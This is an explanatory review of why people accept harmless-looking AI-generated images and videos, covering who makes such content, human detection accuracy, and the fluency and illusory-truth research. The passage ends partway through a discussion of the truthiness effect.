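# Why people accept harmless-looking AI-generated images and videos, and which interventions work

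## What low-stakes synthetic media is and what accepting it means

Synthetic media are images, video and audio made wholly or mostly by artificial intelligence (AI). The best-known examples are deepfakes, which show real people doing things they never did. Much of the synthetic media on social platforms is milder. It shows kittens, gardens, dream kitchens, plates of food, or strangers being kind to animals. Large numbers of people watch and share it, often without asking whether a camera recorded the scene. Several possible explanations for this point to different remedies, so it matters which is right and for whom.

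Some of these clips are obviously artificial. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (Li and Banks, 2026), a study of how Reddit users talk about AI content, describes a one-minute melodrama with 186.5 million views in which a ginger cat with human fingers saves up for a ring and loses his partner to a rich white cat. Other clips are easily mistaken for real footage. In July 2025 a TikTok user posted a night-time video of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline, with a caption about checking the home security camera. Lead Stories' *FAKE Viral Security Camera Video Shows Bunnies Hopping On a Trampoline* (2025) reported more than 57 million views in a day, and Know Your Meme, an encyclopedia of internet culture, reported 148.8 million plays and 18 million likes in two days. One rabbit vanishes partway through and another changes shape, but according to 404 Media's *AI Bunnies on Trampoline Causing Crisis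 of Confidence on TikTok*, the video tricked people who had thought they were immune to AI fakes.

These figures are rough measures of reach. A view is a play rather than a person, and some of the Reddit users in Li and Banks's study suspected that bots inflate the counts. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025) gives a better idea of how common such material is. It covers the top 30 TikTok search results for 13 hashtags in Spain, Germany and Poland in June 2025. About a quarter contained AI imagery. More than 80% of that imagery was photorealistic, and around half of it carried no disclosure. The study doesn't measure the share of AI content in an average user's feed, because it covers only search results, for hashtags such as #health, #history and #trump.

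### Who makes it, and why it pays

Many of the makers are ordinary people after a side income. Michigan Public's *'AI slop' videos may be annoying, but they're racking up views* (2025) profiles Mark Lawrence I Garilao, a 21-year-old computer science student in the Philippines whose cartoon kitten has drawn nearly 500 million views ("AI slop" is a common insult for cheap, mass-produced AI content). Garilao creates the characters with ChatGPT, animates them with KlingAI and spends an hour or two on each clip. Google, which owns YouTube, pays channels based on how many people watch and see the ads. In his best month Garilao made $9,000, more than he could expect to earn in a year in an entry-level job.

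Tang and Wikström of Queensland University of Technology interviewed makers of synthetic media who also drove for Uber or sold goods on the street. One of them, who had lost his job at an internet company, made over US$5,500 from TikTok in one month and sold lessons to housewives, students and the unemployed. Koebler (2024), in *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From*, reported that Facebook was paying creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines for similar content. eWeek's *What Is AI Slop and Why It's Everywhere Online* cites a widely repeated estimate by Kapwing, a video-editing company, that 278 of 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels consisted entirely of AI slop, with 63 billion views between them and perhaps $117 million a year in revenue.

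Makers post a lot and see what catches on. In Stanusch and colleagues' TikTok sample, accounts that post only AI imagery produced 121 of the 140 distinct AI videos. Each attempt costs almost nothing, so one hit can make up for many failures.

A view earns a video's maker the same amount whether the viewer was fooled, amused or barely paying attention. Makers don't need to deceive anyone, but realism can still help them. In *AI-generated pet videos win over young Chinese viewers*, Li (2026) describes a creator with 154,000 followers who switched from cartoon cats to a lifelike video-diary style, partly because she expected more commercial deals. Platforms have pushed back unevenly. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 4.7 billion views. YouTube still allows AI videos that follow its rules, but does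 not pay some of the people who make them, according to *YouTube explains its AI slop policy* (McClure, 2026).

### What counts as low-stakes

Content is low-stakes when a mistake about it seems to have no bad consequences for the viewer, even if it could harm others. This definition uses perceived stakes, which can differ a good deal from the actual ones, because a person's decision whether to check can only depend on what she thinks is at risk.

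Some evidence suggests that perceived stakes affect how people respond to AI images. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) showed six AI images to 105 participants, nearly all undergraduates. Three of the images were low-stakes (mountains, animals, portraits) and three were high-stakes (protests, police, robot troops). On five-point scales, participants were more willing to like the low-stakes images, by about 0.4 points, and found them more believable, by about 0.45 points. They were more interested in looking for further information about the high-stakes images, by about 0.2 points. There was no clear difference in willingness to share.

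I would lean on this only lightly.

Chen and colleagues used only three images of each kind, so a mountain image may have received likes because it was pretty. Every AI image also carried a label disclosing its origin, so "believable" can hardly have meant "taken by a camera". They sorted the images by subject, which is convenient in a laboratory but overlooks that the same picture can be low-stakes for one person and not for another.

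Fake wildlife videos are a clear example of low-stakes synthetic media. In October 2026, Lead Stories' *Prebunk* covered a run of viral AI videos in which ships meet gigantic whales. The clips are low-stakes because a viewer who comes away with the wrong idea of how big whales get loses nothing she would notice. But AI-generated animals do cause problems for other people. WIRED's *AI Slop Is Ruining Cute Animals on the Internet* reports that pet owners, rescue agencies and wildlife groups are asking for safeguards because it is getting harder to tell real animals from invented ones. Axios' *AI slop is ruining all of our favorite places to scroll* (2025) reports a similar complaint from hobbyists about gardening forums and knitting communities.

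An invented holiday destination is harder to classify as low-stakes. A Tasmanian tour website used articles with AI-generated words and images to advertise hot springs at Weldborough, a small town in the north-east of the island. The springs do not exist. Marcus, in *Tourists traveled to Australia for its famous hot springs*, writes of hundreds of tourists heading there, and We Are Explorers quotes a local publican who had spent a couple of months answering calls and visits from people looking for them. The mistake had no consequences for people who only admired the pictures at home, but those who drove there discovered on arrival that they had wasted a trip. The consequences can be much worse. The OECD's *AI-Generated Travel Advice Sends Tourists to Non-Existent and Dangerous Destinations in Peru* (2025) describes travellers whom chatbots had sent to a made-up canyon and who ended up stranded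 in remote areas, out of pocket and possibly in danger. They were misled by text rather than images, but their mistake also seemed harmless until they travelled.

Fake clips of touching rescues after real disasters are another example. Michigan Public mentions clips of celebrities saving people from the Texas floods of July 2025. These are low-stakes for a viewer a thousand miles away, but not for a family in the flooded area or someone choosing where to send a donation. The term "low-stakes" describes the viewer's position, not the clip itself, and plenty of low-stakes content is harmful.

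High-stakes synthetic videos look much like low-stakes ones. Docot (2026), in *Truth, a casualty in Meta's content monetization program*, traces clips in which an AI-generated newsreader told Filipino parents to register online for a nonexistent school grant of up to 10,000 pesos. The clips drew more than 1.5 million views and nearly 11,000 shares, largely from people who stood to gain or lose depending on whether the grant was real. Stakes can also change after publication. Stanusch and colleagues found an AI-generated explosion that its maker had properly labeled but other users reshared as real footage from Iran.

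### The parts of acceptance

Accepting content means taking it at face value, which covers four things that people tend to treat as one: not asking whether it is real, believing the image, believing the claim beside it, and sharing it.

Viewers can accept the same clip in different ways. On 5 December 2026 an X user posted a video of a woman freeing a doe from a crash barrier, with a caption saying that she was the only one who had stopped to help. The post carried a "Made with AI" label, and Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) points out that the barrier changes shape throughout. One viewer might smile and scroll on without wondering whether the video is real, and so may not believe anything about it. Another might take the footage for real but doubt the caption and suspect that somebody staged the rescue. A third might read the label and conclude that the pictures are synthetic, but still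 assume that they re-enact a real event. A fourth might know that the whole thing is invented and send it to his mother because the deer is sweet.

Real viewers differ in these ways too. In an interview in *Adolescents' Experiences of Social Media Content Types and Wellbeing*, a 16-year-old said it would be easy, when not paying attention, to take an AI clip as fact and move on. Shen, Bhatta and colleagues (2025), in *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms*, read 254 comments on Sora, an OpenAI app on which all the videos were AI-generated. Several commenters wrote that they had momentarily forgotten this, and one had been worrying about what the people in the house would think. These comments show that people can take a clip at face value despite knowing it is AI-generated, but not how often this happens.

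Sharing is not closely tied to belief either. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) analysed 82,076 posts on X that the platform's crowd-sourced fact-checking system had flagged as misleading. The 6,024 posts with AI-generated content were less believable than the rest, but more likely to go viral. A language model rated believability, and human coders largely agreed with its ratings. Because every post in the set had attracted a correction, the finding may not apply to low-stakes content that nobody corrects, such as AI-generated kittens.

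### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the viewer could not tell real from synthetic even when trying. Asking such a viewer whether an image or video is real does not help. The answer will be little better than a guess, because the viewer lacks the skill to tell or there is no visible difference to find.

Processing fluency is how easy something feels to perceive or understand, and people may mistake that ease for truth. They would then judge a sharp, familiar, pleasant picture to be real more often than an awkward one, regardless of which one a camera took. If so, asking people whether a picture is real does not remove the bias, and their errors will depend on how easy the picture is to process.

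According to the inattention account, viewers can judge accuracy and care about it, but are not thinking about it at that moment. On this account, asking them whether an image or video is real is enough to correct the inattention. They then look properly, answer about as well as they can, and become less willing to share what they now think is fake.

Indifference means not minding whether the content is real. An indifferent viewer who is asked whether it is real may answer correctly and share it anyway, or answer carelessly because a careful answer isn't worth the effort. Some Reddit users in Li and Banks's study enjoyed clips they knew were AI-generated.

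The bare question therefore separates only some of these explanations. A correct answer counts against inability, at least for that picture, but telling inattention from indifference requires watching what the person does next. A wrong answer is no easier to interpret, since it could come from lack of skill, from a picture that felt right, or from not trying. Chen and colleagues found that people wanted to look things up more when the subject was a protest, but this result is ambiguous too, because people may have remembered to care or may only have cared about protests. The explanations don't exclude one another, and the trampoline rabbits video probably had viewers of all four kinds.

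### Discernment and response bias

Even a simple test of whether people can tell real media from synthetic media needs two measures. Discernment is how well a person's judgments separate the two kinds of media. Response bias is a general tendency to answer "real" or "fake" regardless of what is shown. Suppose two viewers, Mara and Tom, each look at ten AI images and ten real photographs.

| | AI images called fake (of 10) | Real photos called fake (of 10) | Correct answers (of 20) |
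|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 7 | 1 | 16 |
| Tom | 7 | 6 | 11 |

Mara and Tom each catch seven of the ten fakes, but Tom also says "fake" to six of the ten real photographs, while Mara does so for only one. Tom's seven catches therefore show little ability to tell real from fake. Subtracting the real photographs each person called fake from the fakes they caught gives a rough measure of discernment, which is six for Mara and one for Tom. The total number of times each says "fake" shows their bias. Someone with no bias would say it about ten times in twenty, while Mara says it eight times and Tom thirteen.

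This matters most when testing an intervention. If a warning about AI images raises the number of fakes Mara catches from seven to nine, but also raises the number of real photos she doubts from one to three, her gap is still six. The warning has made her more suspicious but no better at telling fakes from real photos. In a study that showed her only fakes, it would have looked like a success.

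## Whether people can tell AI images from photographs when they try

When people are told that some images may be synthetic and asked which ones are, their answers have become less accurate as image generators have improved. *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, a summary by Das for the research group Epoch AI, reports that US adults identified images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, about 71% of the time. For models released since 2025, the figure was 54%.

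If the test set had equal numbers of AI images and photographs, 54% is only slightly better than guessing, which would get half right. If the figure covers AI images alone, its meaning depends on how often the same people call real photographs fake. It is close to guessing if they do so about half the time, and much better than guessing if they rarely do.

*Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest earlier test to measure accuracy on both AI images and real photographs. In 2024, 50,444 people judged images one at a time on a public website. The main set held 149 real photographs and 450 images of people from Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. Visitors correctly identified 76% of the AI images and 74% of the real ones, even though the researchers had left out the 72 images that more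 than 90% of people got right. Among visitors who judged at least ten images, 34% got nine or more of their first ten correct, a score that guessing would produce about 1% of the time. So many people could tell in 2024, but these visitors had chosen to visit a website about spotting fakes, which probably made them keener than the average Facebook user.

*As Good as a Coin Toss*, a study in the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, found much worse results. In an online survey that imitated a news feed, 1,276 people classified images, video and audio as real or AI-generated. Overall accuracy was 51.2%. It was lowest for images, at 49.4%, and was 50.7% for video without sound. Accuracy rose to 55.9% when people saw thirty of the same clips with sound, perhaps because sound gives people another way to notice mistakes.

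*Can consumers spot AI and real photos in 2024?*, a smaller test by the market-research firm Conjointly, found much the same result with seven pairs of images. The table uses the previous section's rough measure of discernment, the share of fakes called fake minus the share of real items called fake.

| Test | Fakes called fake | Real items called fake | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kamali and colleagues (images of people) | 76% | 26% | 50 |
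| *As Good as a Coin Toss* (images, video, audio) | 39% | 35% | 3 |
| Conjointly (seven scenes) | 48% | 49% | −1 |

In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people said "real" nearly two thirds of the time, whether the material was real or synthetic. That is why they did better on real material (64.6% correct) than on synthetic material (38.8%), so the higher score doesn't mean that they recognised real photographs. I would not treat the three rows as a trend over time, because the images, participants and tasks all differed. They do show that people in some fairly recent tests could barely tell real material from synthetic.

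In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues analysed about 287,000 judgments by more than 12,500 players around the world in Microsoft's online quiz. The players were right 62% of the time.

One survey seems to contradict these findings, but its task was easier than judging single images. In *Study: American Consumers Are Not Fooled by AI Generated Images*, Youngblood showed 4,016 Americans pairs of pictures and asked which of the two was AI-generated. They were right 71.63% of the time, as Đuđić Kalinin reports in *Most Americans Aren't Fooled by AI Images, Study Shows*. They could compare the two pictures and knew that exactly one was fake. People scrolling through a feed don't get a real version for comparison. Under the standard statistical model of such judgments, 72% on pairs is equivalent to about 66% on single images, which is close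 to the Microsoft result. People also did far worse than average on some pairs, such as the Eiffel Tower, where 82% took the real photograph for the fake.

### What makes an image hard to spot

How often people recognize AI images depends heavily on the generator. Högemann, Betke and Thomas (2025), in *What you see is not what you get anymore*, asked 104 German-speaking adults to judge 25 real photographs and 25 AI images of landscapes, buildings and interiors, with five AI images from each of five generators. Participants caught 63.7% of the AI images overall but only 29% of those from FLUX.1-dev, which implies about 72% for the other four generators. Five images are too few to rank a generator, and the researchers had picked them by hand. Still, 29% is well below what guessing would produce, so participants mostly took the FLUX.1-dev images for photographs.

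Participants also gave 511 optional written reasons for thinking an image was AI-generated. Some pointed to bent geometry or odd lighting. For newer images, they often said only that the picture looked "too perfect" or slightly uncanny. An expert similarly told CBS News in *Can you spot an AI image?* (2026) that the old giveaways, such as distorted fingers and unnatural eyes, have largely disappeared. The CBS reporter scored three out of 12 on a detection quiz before learning what to look for.

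Accuracy also depends on the subject of the picture, but findings conflict on which subjects are easiest. Players of Microsoft's quiz did best on portraits and struggled with natural and urban landscapes. Högemann and colleagues cite a study of 50 people that found a similar pattern, with accuracy of around 65% for images of men and women, 56.5% for landscapes and 50.8% for other objects. *As Good as a Coin Toss* found the reverse, with accuracy of 46.6% for faces, 49.9% for food, 51.7% for animals and 54.7% for landscapes. The researchers suggest that people take in a face as a whole and so miss small errors that they might notice in an object.

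There is a decent argument that everyday, low-stakes scenes should be the hardest. Kamali and colleagues sort the giveaways in AI images into five kinds:

- impossible anatomy, such as extra fingers
- stylistic oddities, such as waxy skin
- objects that could not work, such as a guitar with slack strings
- broken physics, such as shadows that point different ways
- social implausibility, such as swimsuits at a funeral

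An image of an empty kitchen shows no people, so it has fewer places for visible errors, such as wrong anatomy or an implausible social situation. Viewers also don't know what a stranger's kitchen should look like, as they roughly do for a president. In Conjointly's 2024 test, only 35% of people identified the classroom image as AI-generated, and 47% the living room image.

However, 29% also called the real classroom fake, so people could barely tell the two classrooms apart. The AI portrait of a woman did no better than the living room, at 47%. Given the opposite result in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, I think we can say that everyday scenes are hard, but not that they are reliably harder than faces. The gaps between subjects are mostly around ten points, while the gap between FLUX.1-dev and the other generators was more than forty.

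Simple AI images seem harder to spot than busy ones. In Kamali and colleagues' study, 16% of the AI portraits were among the hardest tenth of images, compared with 3% of the posed group shots. On average, though, candid group shots, the busiest scenes, were nearly as hard to spot as portraits. People spotted 72.7% of AI portraits, 77.2% of full-body shots, 76.2% of posed groups and 73.4% of candid groups.

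Kamali and colleagues conclude that human selection is an important part of what makes AI images convincing. They made more than 3,000 images to get their 450. In a later phase, they generated at least 11 images from each of 39 prompts and showed them to 3,787 people without picking out the good ones. If only one image in ten would pass for a photograph, someone who makes 11 and posts the best one has about a 69% chance of posting a convincing image. Makers of synthetic media work in much this way, and audiences select again by sharing what they like.

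That second round doesn't always favour realism, though. Some of the most popular clips contain obvious mistakes, such as the trampoline rabbit that vanishes partway through the video. An inability to recognise AI video is a poor explanation for why people accept these clips, at least when they look closely.

How long people look also affects their accuracy. On Kamali and colleagues' website, each image after the first five stayed up for one, five, ten or twenty seconds, or for as long as the visitor liked, and the researchers report that display time significantly affected accuracy. *As Good as a Coin Toss* cites 2023 work on video by Josephs and colleagues, in which short exposure and divided attention, both normal on a phone, each made detection worse.

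### Nobody asks in a feed

Every score so far comes from people who were asked only to judge whether something was real, and that question makes them look for mistakes. On Kamali and colleagues' website, people began by calling 63% of images fake, though this tendency weakened after a few images. *As Good as a Coin Toss* used a feed-like survey and removed some of the artificial conditions of earlier experiments, such as telling participants what proportion of items would be synthetic, but it still asked about every item.

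People could catch a much smaller share of fakes while scrolling than when they try to spot them. Suppose a viewer catches 54% of fakes when she asks herself whether an image is real, but she asks about only one image in ten. She then catches about 5% of the fakes she scrolls past. With the 76% hit rate of Kamali and colleagues' visitors, she would catch about 8%, so even a big improvement in skill changes little if people rarely ask. The one-in-ten figure is invented, and real viewers presumably ask more often about images that look strange.

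Researchers can measure unprompted suspicion of AI only by giving people some other task and seeing whether AI comes up, and there is little evidence of this kind. Pipeline Mag's *AI Images Only Lose Trust Once Someone Suspects They're Fake* (2026) describes a study by Nielsen Norman Group, a firm that researches how people use websites. Participants saw web pages whose main picture was either an AI image or a stock photograph, and the researchers asked whether they trusted the company behind the page. On average, the AI images did not reduce trust. Trust fell only when participants suspected AI, and some suspected it in real photographs, including one who dismissed a picture of real people as looking fake.

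Pipeline Mag marks its article as AI-generated, so I would not put much weight on the details. If the account is right, some people become suspicious without being prompted, but their suspicion doesn't reliably identify the fake pictures.

People may also notice an error without concluding that the image or video is fake. Kamali and colleagues mention a deepfake study in which participants noticed visual errors but rarely connected them with manipulation. This would help explain how a clip with an obvious glitch can fool so many people. For example, someone who sees a rabbit vanish may blame the night camera.

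These tests could make people look worse at spotting AI images than they are, because they measure only what people can tell from the picture itself. *As Good as a Coin Toss* deliberately left out captions, like counts and other users' comments, and participants could not check where an item came from. In a feed, a viewer can open the account and see forty near-identical kittens, which suggests that the images are AI-generated. But I suspect it matters more that nothing in a feed prompts people to check, because few people open the account of someone who has posted a kitten.

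### Confidence, experience and age

Most people think they are better at telling AI images from photographs than they are. In a survey of 1,509 US adults in summer 2025, Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content*, 57% were at least somewhat confident that they could tell whether content was AI-generated, and 34% were not confident. The survey asked about text, images and video together and didn't test people's ability, and someone who often spots crude AI pictures has some grounds for confidence. Other studies measured both confidence and accuracy. In September 2025, Conjointly tested 301 US adults on six real images and six from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Can consumers distinguish real and AI images?* reports that 42% felt confident or extremely confident, but accuracy was low.

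Being exceptionally good at recognising faces helps only a little. TechSpot describes an experiment in which researchers at two Australian universities tested 125 people on real and AI-generated faces, including 36 "super-recognisers" who have this ability. Ordinary participants did slightly better than chance, and the super-recognisers did slightly better than them. Both groups were equally overconfident.

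One plausible reason people overestimate their ability to spot fakes is that they remember the ones they caught but normally never learn about the ones they missed. This overconfidence would also make them less likely to check, because they expect a fake to look fake.

Familiarity with AI seems to help very little. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, people who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and those who said they were unfamiliar scored 51.1%. Högemann and colleagues found no significant effect of using AI tools, working in media or having photo-editing experience, and their confidence data suggest that the more experienced groups may have been overconfident. Deliberate training does raise scores in some experiments.

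Older people do somewhat worse, but age is a poor guide to how well a particular person will do. In *As Good as a Coin Toss*, age was a significant predictor but explained only about 4% of the differences between people, and the decline with age was smaller for images and silent video than for audio. Högemann and colleagues also found that the odds of correct detection fell with age, though a 260-person study they cite found no significant difference between age groups.

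Young children also do badly. Langer, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Children's susceptibility to content generated by artificial intelligence*, tested 37 children aged 6 to 10 over video calls. An experimenter introduced a "SmartBot", which stood for AI, and a human teacher, and showed that both could produce stories and pictures. The children then judged whether each of 128 short texts, artworks, faces and pictures of objects came from the SmartBot or the teacher, knowing that exactly half came from each. The children got 49% right, while 49 adults aged 18 to 34 got 59% on the same items.

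Those scores mix photographs with texts and paintings, and the images came from generators that were already old by 2026, so children would probably find current images harder to identify. Children whose parents reported more use of devices at home did worse. The study had 37 children, mostly from well-off families, so this link could easily reflect some other difference between households. Still, it is some evidence against the idea that growing up with screens teaches children to spot fakes.

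### What people manage together

People do better when they can discuss an image and take their time. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) studied r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum whose members judge whether images and clips are real. In some posts, the submitter knows the answer and sends it privately to a bot, which publishes it after 12 hours with a score for how strongly the commenters leaned towards AI. Commenters can't see the answer or the score before then.

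Elmas had both the answer and the score for 285 such posts, 119 of them AI-generated and 166 real. The group judged 72.3% correctly, moderately better than the 58% it would have scored by calling every post real. It caught 80% of the AI posts but also called 33% of the real ones AI. That 47-point difference is about what individual visitors achieved in Kamali and colleagues' study with images from 2024.

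It is hard to know how much of this comes from discussion. The members are enthusiasts, they can zoom in and search, and submitters choose posts they expect to be tricky. The 285 posts are fewer than a third of the posts of this type, because many submitters never confirmed the answer or too few people commented in time. The group did better on AI videos, missing 3 of 21, than on AI photographs, where it missed 16 of 74. It was about as likely to wrongly call a real video AI as a real photograph.

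Like Mara after her warning in the earlier example, the group caught more AI posts over the year by becoming more suspicious of all posts. The odds that it would mistake a real post for AI rose by about 16% a month. Its accuracy on AI posts improved at a similar rate, and its overall accuracy did not change significantly.

The commenters' reasons also suggest that they mostly relied on the wrong kind of evidence. Among the roughly 10,000 comments that gave reasons, 70% cited how the item looked or sounded, such as its lighting or anatomy, and only 4% traced it to its source. Source tracing appears 4.3 times as often in the bot's short summaries of the group's arguments as in individual comments. One member can find the original photograph and post a link for everyone else in the thread to use.

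## Why easy-to-process content feels true: repetition, photos and realism

A viewer who sees nothing wrong with a picture still forms an impression of whether it is real. Many psychologists think such impressions depend partly on processing fluency, the felt ease of taking something in. They have tested the idea mostly with sentences. The best-known result is the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to judge repeated statements truer than new ones. Researchers have published experiments on it since 1977.

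### The two-phase experiment

Researchers choose statements that sound plausible but that few people know to be true or false, such as "Women get hiccups more often than men". In the exposure phase, each participant reads half of them, usually while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. In the test phase, minutes or weeks later, participants see all the statements in random order and judge how true each one is. The researchers swap the halves between participants, so every statement is familiar to some people and new to others. If the familiar statements are rated truer, the earlier reading must be the cause.

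In *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021), 51 American adults rated statements on a scale from 1 (not truthful) to 6 (very truthful). New statements averaged 3.76, while statements the participants had read once, a week earlier, averaged 4.27.

According to the fluency account, the difference arises because a sentence takes less effort to read the second time. The reader feels this ease without noticing where it comes from and takes it as a sign that the sentence is true. This is usually a sensible habit. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) points out that people tend to surround themselves with sources they have reason to trust, so a claim they have met before is somewhat more likely to be true than a new one. The habit misleads them when the ease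 comes from something unrelated to truth, such as an advertiser repeating a claim.

Features other than repetition can also make a claim easier to process. *When photos backfire* (Zhang, Newman and Schwarz, 2021) lists experiments in which people found claims truer when the text had an easy-to-read colour contrast, the audio was clear or the wording rhymed. Ease could explain all of these results, which repetition does not explain. People can also learn to treat ease as a sign of falsehood, as participants did in an experiment described by Bell and colleagues after learning that everything in the first phase had been false. This is weaker evidence that people judge truth by ease than it looks, since participants could simply have reasoned that anything familiar must be false.

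According to a related theory, the referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the things a statement mentions. This makes the statement more coherent and therefore easier to process. If the theory is right, repeating the meaning in different words should also make the statement feel truer, and it seems to.

### How large the effect is, and when it shrinks

Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 366 estimates from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, people rated repeated statements as truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (g = 0.37). If the ratings of new statements follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement would rank above about 64% of them.

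That figure includes a correction for missing studies. There were fewer small experiments with weak or negative results than expected, and an earlier review had found that 96% of studies reported a statistically significant effect. Most of the studies also raised some concern about bias, mainly because the researchers hadn't registered their plans in advance, but these studies didn't find reliably larger effects than the others.

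The size varied a lot with what people read and what they did when they first read it:

| Condition | Effect (g) |
|---|---|
| All studies | 0.37 |
| Trivia and other standard statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| First phase: just reading or listening | 0.47 |
| First phase: an unrelated task | 0.42 |
| First phase: judging whether each statement is true | 0.10 |
| First phase: a cue that the statement is false | −0.18 |

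The negative number in the last row means that people judged repeated statements less true than new ones. Ye and colleagues found no reliable difference between true and false statements. Repetition made people more inclined to say "true" about everything, which is a response bias in the sense of the Mara and Tom example and doesn't help anyone tell true from false.

The figure for headlines matters because social media posts look more like headlines than like trivia. Ye and colleagues suggest that it may be so low because headline studies often didn't choose items whose truth was hard to guess, and because the look of a social media post may put readers on their guard.

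A newer experiment counts against the second reason. Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, had 165 people read 40 difficult trivia statements and rate how interesting they were. After a five-minute break, they saw these and 40 new statements as Instagram-style posts and judged each one true or false. The odds of a "true" answer were 6.94 times higher for repeated statements, which means a typical participant would call about 54% of the new statements true and about 89% of the repeated ones. Participants were also more certain of their answers for repeated statements, by 1.3 points on a six-point scale.

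This effect is much larger than the pooled average, probably in part because the break was short and the statements were very obscure. Participants also saw the statements first as plain text and only later as posts, but there was no sign that the Instagram format made them cautious.

Half of the participants could also see how many likes each post had, but this didn't weaken the effect of repetition. A low count (500 to 2,000 likes rather than 20,000 to 80,000) reduced belief in new statements from about 57% to 49%. It barely changed belief in repeated statements, though the difference between the two effects wasn't statistically significant. Stump and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the answers and response times. They estimated that people relied on ease of processing in about 74% of judgments of repeated statements and on actual knowledge in fewer than 1% of judgments.

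People rarely know whether a statement is true when researchers have chosen it for its difficulty, and findings about easier statements conflict. Hassan and Barber cite experiments in which repetition raised belief even in "The fastest land animal is the leopard", which contradicts what most people have learned. They also cite one in which it raised belief that the earth is a perfect square. Ye and colleagues report that repetition doesn't reliably increase belief in extremely implausible statements. Most low-stakes content is far more plausible than a square earth. An AI-generated picture of a kitten in a basket, for example, shows something that happens all the time.

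### What further repetitions add

Hassan and Barber ran two experiments on how belief in a statement grows with repetition. They showed people some statements once and others up to 9 times in the first experiment and up to 27 times in the second, then asked them a week later to rate how true the statements were.

| Times seen before | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
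| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 27 | | 4.87 |

One earlier reading produced about half of the total gain in each experiment. Each further repetition added less, and beyond nine the gains were no longer statistically significant. The experiments were small (51 and 57 people) because only about a third of those who signed up finished both sessions and passed the attention checks. In the first session, people rated the same trivia repeatedly for about an hour, so those who finished may not be typical.

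If repetition affects pictures the same way, a viral clip has most of its effect on a viewer's belief the second time she sees it. Platforms that let accounts copy each other's popular posts make a second viewing likely.

Repetition can also backfire when it looks like persuasion. Hassan and Barber describe a study in which readers saw the same sentence about microcredit up to seven times in one newspaper interview. The readers came to trust the speaker less, which cancelled some of the gain in belief. Reposting a picture of a kitten is unlikely to provoke this reaction because it doesn't look like an attempt to persuade.

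Some people are consistently more swayed by repetition than others. De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025), in *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, found that this susceptibility behaves like a stable personal trait. They tested groups of 113 and 430 people five times over 33 days and collected 108,600 judgments. Intelligence doesn't seem to explain the differences. Ye and colleagues cite work in which the effect was just as robust across levels of cognitive ability, and even when researchers paid people to be accurate.

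### Judging truth at first sight

The lowest figure for a task in the first table, 0.10, comes from studies in which people judged the truth of statements on first encountering them. Bell and colleagues show how this works in two large experiments that differed in one instruction.

In two experiments, participants saw 60 claims about products from invented brands, such as Yabu and Pulki. Some claims were labelled as advertising, some as the results of scientific studies, and some had no label. After ten simple sums, participants rated the truth of 120 claims, half of them new. In the first experiment, 527 people just read the claims at first, and later rated the repeated ones as truer than the new ones, which is known as the illusory truth effect. In the second, 519 different people rated the truth of each claim as they first read it, and the effect disappeared. The effect size for repetition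 (partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1) was 0.23 in the first experiment and less than 0.01 in the second.

Labels had very little effect by comparison. People who had only read a claim labeled "Advertising" in bright red later believed it about as much as one labeled "Study."

Bell and colleagues think that people who judge a claim mentally tag it as "true" or "false". When people see the claim again, they can sometimes recall the tag instead of relying on how easy the claim feels to process. Advertising in the set of claims didn't lower belief in repeated claims, whether it made up 20% or 60% of the set. This counts against a rival explanation the researchers considered, that judging claims makes people notice how many are untrustworthy and so distrust anything familiar.

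The two instructions went to separate samples in separate experiments, so something else about the samples could have contributed. However, the pooled results from dozens of estimates point the same way. The protection also wears off. Bell and colleagues cite a study in which the illusory truth effect returned after a week, and Ye and colleagues say it returns after about two days.

Asking "Is this true?" helps when people do it as they first see a claim, before it has become familiar. Bell and colleagues asked everyone this question in the test phase, and people who had only read the claims the first time still found the familiar ones truer. The pooled effect of repetition was 0.38 with a warning just before the test and 0.37 without one, so warnings at that point didn't help either. But the first encounter is when someone scrolling past a pleasant picture is least likely to ask.

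### A photo beside a claim

A claim can also become easier to take in without repetition. In the truthiness effect, a related photo makes a claim seem truer even though the photo proves nothing. Zhang and colleagues trace this finding to experiments that Newman and others published in 2012.

In the first of these, 92 psychology students in New Zealand saw 80 celebrity names, half of them obscure. Half of the names came with a photo of the person at work. One name, obscure at least to people outside New Zealand, was John Key, the country's prime minister at the time. His photo showed him at a podium beside a flag. The students had three seconds to judge a claim about each name. For half of the students the claim was "This famous person is alive", and for the other half it was "This famous person is dead".

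The photos made students more likely to answer "true" to both claims, "alive" and "dead". Testing both claims made it possible to distinguish this general lean towards "true" from the use of photos as evidence. If students had treated a picture of a man speaking at a podium as weak evidence that he was alive, it should have raised belief in "alive" and lowered belief in "dead". The effect was clearest for obscure names, and a repeat with 48 Canadian students produced the same pattern.

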